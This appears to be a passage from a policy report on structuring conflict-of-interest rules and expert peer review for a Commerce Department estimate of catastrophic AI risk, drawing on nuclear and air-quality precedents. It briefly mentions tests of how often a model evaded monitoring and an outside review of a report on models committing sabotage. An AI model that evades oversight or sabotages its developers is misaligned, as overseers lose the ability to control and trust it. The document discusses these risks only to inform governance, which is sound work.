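Reviewing the Commerce draft requires several kinds of knowledge, only some of which come from working with AI models. The Commerce Department can therefore keep most people with conflicts off the panel and still use what they know. It has several ways to do this, each with a weakness.

### Experts from other fields

Engineers and statisticians have long estimated the chances of disasters that have rarely or never happened. A probabilistic risk analyst who has never trained a model can still notice when a draft wrongly treats connected failures as independent. Suppose a developer's own tests miss one dangerous model in ten, and outside tests also miss one in ten. If the two kinds of test fail independently, one dangerous model in 100 gets past both. If they miss the same models, one in ten does, and an estimate that assumed independence would be ten times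 too low.

A specialist in expert elicitation could compare the staff's work with written standards, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024). A related commission document lists four phases: planning, pre-elicitation work, the elicitation itself, and final documentation with a review by the sponsor. A statistician could recalculate the range using other rules for combining answers. A forecasting researcher could check whether anyone will be able to tell in 2040 if the event has happened.

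The main objection is that these reviewers may approve a clearly worded question that makes no sense. Suppose the staff asked for the chance that a dangerous model "escapes" from its developer. An elicitation specialist might find the wording clear, but anyone who works with AI would point out that some developers publish their models for download, and "escape" has no meaning for a model that anyone can already download.

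Experts from other fields can also have ties to AI. A nuclear engineer's employer, for example, may sell electricity to data centers. Reviews within the nuclear field can also include people from industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *SOARCA Peer Review Committee*, which reviewed a study of severe reactor accidents, included a program manager from the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research organization, and a vice president of an engineering firm. The department should ask reactor specialists the same financial questions it asks computer scientists.

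### Dividing the charge

OMB allows an agency to assign different reviewers to different chapters or topics of a long and complex report. The Commerce Department could ask some reviewers about the method, including whether the staff chose experts fairly and combined their answers sensibly. It could ask others about technical inputs, such as what current models can do and how developers test them. Only the technical questions require people who have worked closely with frontier models, so the department would need fewer reviewers with that experience.

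*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar division for audits of AI companies. Lead auditors would hold no direct equity in the company they audit. Recent employees of AI companies could still join as subcontractors with a narrow technical task if a long waiting period would exclude too many people. The paper acknowledges that a lead auditor might serve as a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work, and suggests making lead auditors sign their findings.

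Even when the charge is divided, a reviewer who answers only a narrow question can change the whole estimate. Suppose a technical reviewer who owns shares in an AI developer persuades the staff that a worrying test result was an accident of how the test was built. Several experts had relied on that result, so the staff ask them again, and the estimate halves from 1–8 percent to 0.5–4 percent. Dividing the charge reduces the number of AI specialists the panel needs, but it doesn't make it safe to appoint a shareholder.

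Reviewers can also miss mistakes that none of their assigned questions cover, so each reviewer should read the whole draft, even if she formally answers only part of the charge.

### Developers' staff as witnesses

The nuclear industry has a procedure that separates giving evidence from judging it. In 1997 the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) published a method for estimating earthquake hazards, because experts could interpret the same limited data in legitimate but very different ways. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission updated its guidance on the method in 2018. The main roles are:

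- **Resource experts** present data impartially, including the limits of the data, without saying what the data imply for the hazard.
- **Proponent experts** argue for a particular model and defend it against challenge, but have no part in deciding how much weight it gets.
- **The technical integration team** evaluates the evidence, builds the hazard model and justifies the weights.
- **The participatory peer review panel** follows the project from the beginning and checks whether the team considered the relevant evidence and justified its decisions.

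In the more demanding versions, these people meet at three workshops. At the first, they identify the important data. At the second, proponents of rival models debate in front of the team. At the third, the team defends its preliminary model against questions from the peer reviewers. The team then finishes the model, aiming to represent the best estimate, the shape of the uncertainty around it, and the outer limits of what experts can defend. US reactor operators used this process to reassess their earthquake hazards after the Fukushima disaster.

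The Commerce staff correspond roughly to the integration team, and the outside reviewers to the peer review panel. An Anthropic engineer could appear before them as a resource expert and report how often a model evaded monitoring in tests, how many tests the company ran and what the tests could not detect. If she wanted to argue that 8 percent was too high, she would have to say openly that she was now speaking as a proponent. In either case, she would leave before the reviewers discussed the range. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance, even a member of the integration team may temporarily act as a proponent if everyone knows about the switch. Some people who did so later recommended against their own models.

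The weakness of this arrangement is that the witness chooses what to report. An engineer who describes ten successful tests but omits one that failed may influence the panel more than she could have as one reviewer among nine. Besides requiring witnesses to disclose their financial ties, the department should ask in writing for a list of every relevant test the company ran, including those it stopped early.

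The nuclear procedure is not especially strict about financial conflicts of interest. Its guidance says that a potential conflict does not necessarily disqualify a participant, though projects should document it. The procedure was also written for natural hazards, and even for floods and high winds, the 2018 guidance found too little experience to support detailed instructions. It also states that no quantitative test can prove that a team has captured the full range of defensible views. Unlike a geological fault, AI developers can change their behavior in response to an official estimate.

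One precaution in the guidance that would transfer easily is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees. SSHAC projects can present early results in relative terms, so that experts see which assumptions matter without seeing the actual hazard. The Commerce Department could likewise send reviewers the chapters on method a week before it sends them the range of 1 to 8 percent, so that they judge the rule for combining answers before they know whether they like the result.

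The other precaution, used in SSHAC projects, is to ask peer reviewers whether the team has adequately justified its model, not whether they agree with it. A professor who puts the risk at 40 percent could honestly conclude that the Commerce staff had adequately justified an estimate of 1 to 8 percent and still think it was wrong.

### Reviewers with opposed views

A panel with both a pessimist and a skeptic has someone inclined to challenge each side's assumptions. OMB expects competing views to make a review sharper. Beyond appointing both, the department could ask each to name the three choices in the draft that most distort the estimate, then have them exchange lists and write replies. Criticisms that both reviewers accept deserve particular attention from the staff.

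Officials may wrongly assume that the truth lies halfway between the two reviewers' estimates. If one reviewer says 40 percent and the other says 0.1 percent, the geometric mean is 2 percent, well inside the department's range, while the arithmetic mean is about 20 percent, far above it. Neither average shows whether the draft is sound. The department should therefore ask the two reviewers to identify mistakes in the draft and should not ask them for a compromise number. It also needs other reviewers who can judge which of the two has the better argument on a particular point.

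### Letting someone else choose

An outside organizer can keep officials who want a certain answer from choosing the people who check it. OMB lists scientific societies, firms that specialize in peer review and experienced nonprofits as possible organizers. It notes that the Energy Department has used the American Society of Mechanical Engineers to identify potential reviewers from various scientific societies.

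Specialist organizers can also keep reviewers separate from a document's sponsors and authors. TERA, which runs scientific review meetings, sets rules for this in *Peer Review Participant Roles*. Sponsors and authors agree not to communicate with panel members before the meeting, and during it they should discuss the document informally with a reviewer only if the reviewer starts the conversation. TERA also usually does not announce the panel's membership in advance, to protect members from influence. Withholding the names would keep the public from reporting a nominee's undisclosed ties, so the organizer of the Commerce review should publish them early and forbid developers and department officials to contact the nominees.

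The department would still choose the organizer, write the charge and pay the bill, so an organizer that wants to be hired again might hesitate to appoint six severe critics. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse that would assign auditors to AI companies so that the companies could not pick their own. An organizer could similarly list several qualified people for each seat and draw one by lot, which would give the department less reason to complain about the organizer's choices or reward them.

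The department could instead ask the National Academies to review the draft. The Academies have detailed conflict rules, experience with similar committees and a public reputation to protect, and a Commerce official could not easily replace a critical member. However, their conflict rules have drawn serious criticism, particularly over the drug-waste committee. Under the Bulletin, an Academies review replaces the ordinary requirements, including the agency's published reply to its reviewers, so the department should promise in advance to publish a reply anyway.

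### A jointly funded institute

The Bulletin also names the Health Effects Institute, a nonprofit, as a respected third party that could carry out a whole assessment for an agency. In 1977, the Clean Air Act required vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions. According to the institute's slides, *Building Trusted Science To Inform Often Controversial Decisions*, the companies and the EPA got on badly, and each side produced science to defend its position. The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives agreed there had to be a better way, and the institute opened in 1980.

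The EPA and the motor vehicle industry share the core costs of the Health Effects Institute, and an independent board oversees it. Its energy program divides the selection of research among three groups. According to HEI Energy, a special panel reviews the scientific quality of proposals, a research committee recommends which to fund, and the board then checks the procedures and independence of the selection. The institute says its research has played a prominent role in US air quality standards (Health Effects Institute's *Energy Research Program* (2025)).

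An AI version of the Health Effects Institute could commission tests, hold confidential information from several developers and produce a risk estimate that neither the government nor the companies could easily dismiss. It need not cost much by industry standards. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) records a $25 million grant for 2015 to 2020, or roughly $5 million a year, which is about half the yearly budget of the Commerce Department's AI testing center.

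The model works only if neither funder can threaten the institute, which would be harder to arrange in AI. When GAO, Congress's audit office, examined the institute in *Air Quality Standards* (1986), 24 automobile and engine manufacturers were contributing. If they had split half of the budget equally, each would have supplied about 2 percent of the total. If five frontier developers split half of an AI institute's budget equally, each would supply 10 percent, and losing one would hurt. GAO also found that the institute had completed only four of its 49 research projects six years after it opened, so an AI institute founded to review the Commerce draft would be too late to do so.

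Using an outside institute in this way also requires approval from the head of OIRA, in consultation with the White House science office. A White House official would therefore have to approve an arrangement meant to protect the estimate from political pressure.

### Who pays for the review and for the tests

Recent proposals for independent auditing mostly address the problem that AI companies choose and pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues list other sources of money: insurers, a pool run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, and businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They favor studying insurers and regulators, because neither has its own reason to want a flattering audit. They say that evidence on these alternatives is limited and don't recommend one. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organizations that test or audit AI and would gain from more auditing.

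The Federation of American Scientists proposes relying on accredited private auditors because, it argues, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But its proposed clearinghouse would operate under direct government oversight, so it could come under the same political influence as those agencies. The proposal is more convincing as a way to reduce developers' power over auditors than as a way to reduce the President's power over them.

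The Commerce review costs too little to need any of these funding proposals. Paying nine reviewers $200 an hour for 80 hours each would cost $144,000, about 1.4 percent of the testing center's yearly budget, so the department has no good reason to accept developers' money for it. The proposals matter more for the tests that the draft cites as evidence, since those can cost far more and developers now choose many of the people who run them.

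In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) questions whether the country needs a private auditing industry. She writes that with roughly five frontier developers, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a system of private assessors built from scratch. This would free assessors from dependence on their clients but make the evidence depend on the government. If the department's testing center both ran the tests and wrote the risk estimate, the outside panel would need members who could check both.

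### A nine-member panel

In the worked example, the department hires an outside organizer, which selects and supervises nine reviewers. They hear witnesses together for two days and then write separate reports. Because the organizer supervises them, the outside experts are not federal employees. The 2021 National Academies policy and the stricter parts of the 2003 version therefore apply to them. The table also lists five people who do not get a seat.

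| Candidate | Expertise | Ties | Applicable rule | Role, or reason for exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nuclear risk analyst at a university | How accidents develop | Research contract with a reactor operator | No conflict unless the planned rule would affect the operator's income | Looks for connected failures that the draft treats as independent |
| 2. Elicitation specialist at a university | Questioning experts about rare events | None | No conflict | Checks the questions and the choice of experts; chairs the hearing |
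| 3. Statistician at the Energy Department | Combining uncertain estimates | Federal salary | Federal ethics law; she works for a different department | Recalculates the range by other methods |
| 4. Forecasting researcher at a nonprofit | Accuracy of predictions | Employer funded by Coefficient Giving | Disclosure, if Coefficient has no stake in the rule | Checks the definition of the event |
| 5. Computer science professor who has published an estimate of 40 percent | Behavior of AI models | Merit-based grant from Coefficient | A point of view; the department discloses it | Looks for choices that lowered the estimate |
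| 6. Computer science professor who calls the risk negligible | Machine learning | Merit-based Google grant with freedom to publish | Exempt from the conflict rule; the department discloses the grant anyway | Looks for choices that raised the estimate |
| 7. Researcher at a nonprofit that tests frontier models | Tests for dangerous abilities | Employer gets free computing from developers | No conflict if the nonprofit sells them nothing; disclosure | Checks the test results in the draft |
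| 8. Former researcher at a frontier developer | Training and internal use of models | Left three years ago and sold all her shares | Relevant relationship; disclosure | Checks what the draft assumes about developers |
| 9. Biosecurity analyst at a federal research center | Misuse of AI for weapons | Federal contracts, but none with the department's testing center | Independent of the sponsoring agency | Checks the scenarios for deliberate attacks |
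| Current OpenAI researcher | Unreleased models | Salary and shares | Conflict, avoidable because candidate 8 is available | Excluded; testifies |
| Former employee with $400,000 of developer shares | Recent training methods | The shares | Conflict until she sells | Excluded; testifies |
| Scientist at the department's testing center | Government testing | Employed by the sponsoring agency | Barred | Excluded; can answer factual questions as one of the department's staff |
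| Professor whose probability is in the draft | AI risk | Supplied part of the evidence | Took part in developing the draft | Excluded; confirms that the staff reported her answer correctly |
| Policy director of a group that wants AI development halted | AI policy | A duty to argue for a halt | Conflict under the 2003 version | Excluded; may argue as a proponent |

Only seats 5 to 8 require close knowledge of AI models. In the earlier illustration, 12 qualified AI experts neither worked for a developer nor held shares in one, so the organizer would start with an average of three candidates per seat. That is a small pool, because a seat meant for a skeptic can't go to just any available expert. The other five seats can be filled from much larger professions.

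Two members depend on Coefficient, directly or through an employer, which is within the limit suggested earlier for a panel of six. If the testing nonprofit also gets most of its money from Coefficient, the organizer should replace the forecasting researcher, whose skills are the easiest to find elsewhere. The organizer should also ask all nine for their own estimates of the defined event's probability before appointing them. If seven answered between 10 and 30 percent, the single skeptic would be outnumbered, but nobody could edit out his criticisms if the reviewers wrote separate reports.

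The panel would need little change if the department ran it as a federal advisory committee instead. None of the nine members holds shares in an AI company, so the most common problem under the criminal conflict-of-interest statute would not arise. Ethics lawyers would still have to check the interests of each member's employer.

The confidentiality agreements of candidates 7 and 8 are a more practical obstacle. The organizer should read both agreements before making an offer, and ask the developers to waive them for this review. If a developer refuses, the department has a reason to question it further.

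### A strict ban, or disclosure alone

A ban on all industry ties, past or present, would remove the skeptic with the Google grant, the model tester and the former employee. If the ban also counted Coefficient's connection with Anthropic shares, it would remove the forecasting researcher and the pessimist too, leaving four of the nine. The organizer could look instead for a skeptic with a government grant and an academic who tests models that anyone can download. It might also ask for a tester from Britain's AI Security Institute, which has over 100 technical staff. A strict rule could exclude that tester too, since OpenAI has contributed to a research fund the institute created.

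If disclosure were the only requirement, the organizer could replace candidates 7, 8 and 9 with current researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Bulletin would not ordinarily allow this, because the department must apply a conflict policy to outside reviewers. To seat all three, the department would have to declare their conflicts unavoidable even though qualified people without conflicts were available. These researchers would know the newest models, but none could freely describe an unreleased one in front of employees of two competitors. The panel might learn more from each company in a separate closed hearing.

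To compare the three versions, suppose the draft contains four mistakes. The staff dropped the highest expert answer as an outlier without saying so. They told the experts that developers finish testing a model before anyone uses it, although engineers at one company had used a new model internally for two months before testing ended. They cited tests run with the models' safeguards switched on, which are weak evidence of what a thief could do with a stolen model. The whole estimate also depended on an unstated assumption that every developer would withdraw a model that failed a test.

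| Mistake in the draft | Nine-member panel | Strict ban | Disclosure alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped the highest answer | Found by the statistician | Found by the statistician | Found by the statistician |
| Ignored internal use before testing | Probably found by the former employee | Probably missed | Found if an employee of that company may speak |
| Relied on tests with safeguards on | Found by the model tester | Perhaps found by an academic tester | Probably found |
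| Assumed that developers withdraw dangerous models | Probably found by the pessimist | Probably found if a pessimist remains | Possibly found, but awkward for employees to raise |

These are guesses about how such people would behave, but they suggest that a panel chosen under a strict ban would know less about what happens inside companies, especially before a model's release. The disclosure panel has that knowledge, but three of its members would have to question their employers' promises in a published report. If none of the three objected to the assumption about withdrawing models, readers would also have trouble telling whether the assumption was sound or nobody wanted to challenge it.

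A strict rule excluding anyone who has taken a developer's money would be easier to defend at a congressional hearing, but the panel would lose industry knowledge. The department could recover some of it by calling developers' former employees as witnesses. But witnesses answer the questions they are asked, and a panel without industry experience might never ask whether engineers use models before testing them.

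### Whether outsiders can judge claims about frontier models

A developer could object that any panel that excludes the developer's current employees is guessing. The strongest argument for this is that much of the evidence is secret. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessors usually can't see a company's internal processes, its safety culture or the AI systems it uses only internally. They estimate that the specialized organizations assessing frontier AI safety have only a few hundred full-time employees. A panel that reads last spring's test results may also be judging a model that the company has already replaced.

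But a developer can show confidential material to people it doesn't employ. METR, an outside group, reviewed the methods and evidence behind Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. METR has also examined an unredacted safety document and told the public whether the redactions were reasonable. For the Commerce review, a developer could let two reviewers read confidential test results in a secure room on its premises, while the rest of the panel relied on their account. This would fit the Bulletin's rules, which require agencies to respect confidential business information.

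Current employees also lack some of what the review needs. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control, and that OpenAI proposes having the Commerce Department's testing center develop methods with the companies it measures. An OpenAI engineer may know exactly how a model behaved last month, but she has no accepted way to convert that behavior into a probability for 2040, so she must rely on judgment, as the professors do. Her advantage is greatest for claims about present models and shrinks as the forecast gets longer.

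The panel will not be able to verify some claims. According to Brundage and colleagues, the two highest levels of assurance they define are not yet feasible, and auditors cannot yet rule out that a company has deceived them in a way that matters. Employees may be unable to rule out such deception either, since few of them see everything their company does.

The department can deal with such a claim by showing how much the risk estimate depends on it. Suppose the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent if developers secure their models as they say, and at 6 percent if they don't. If the staff are 75 percent confident in the developers' claim, the combined estimate is 3 percent (0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6). If they are 50 percent confident, it is 4 percent. Reviewers who cannot verify the claim can still insist that the draft include all these numbers, and a developer that thinks 4 percent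 is unfair can give someone access to check its security.
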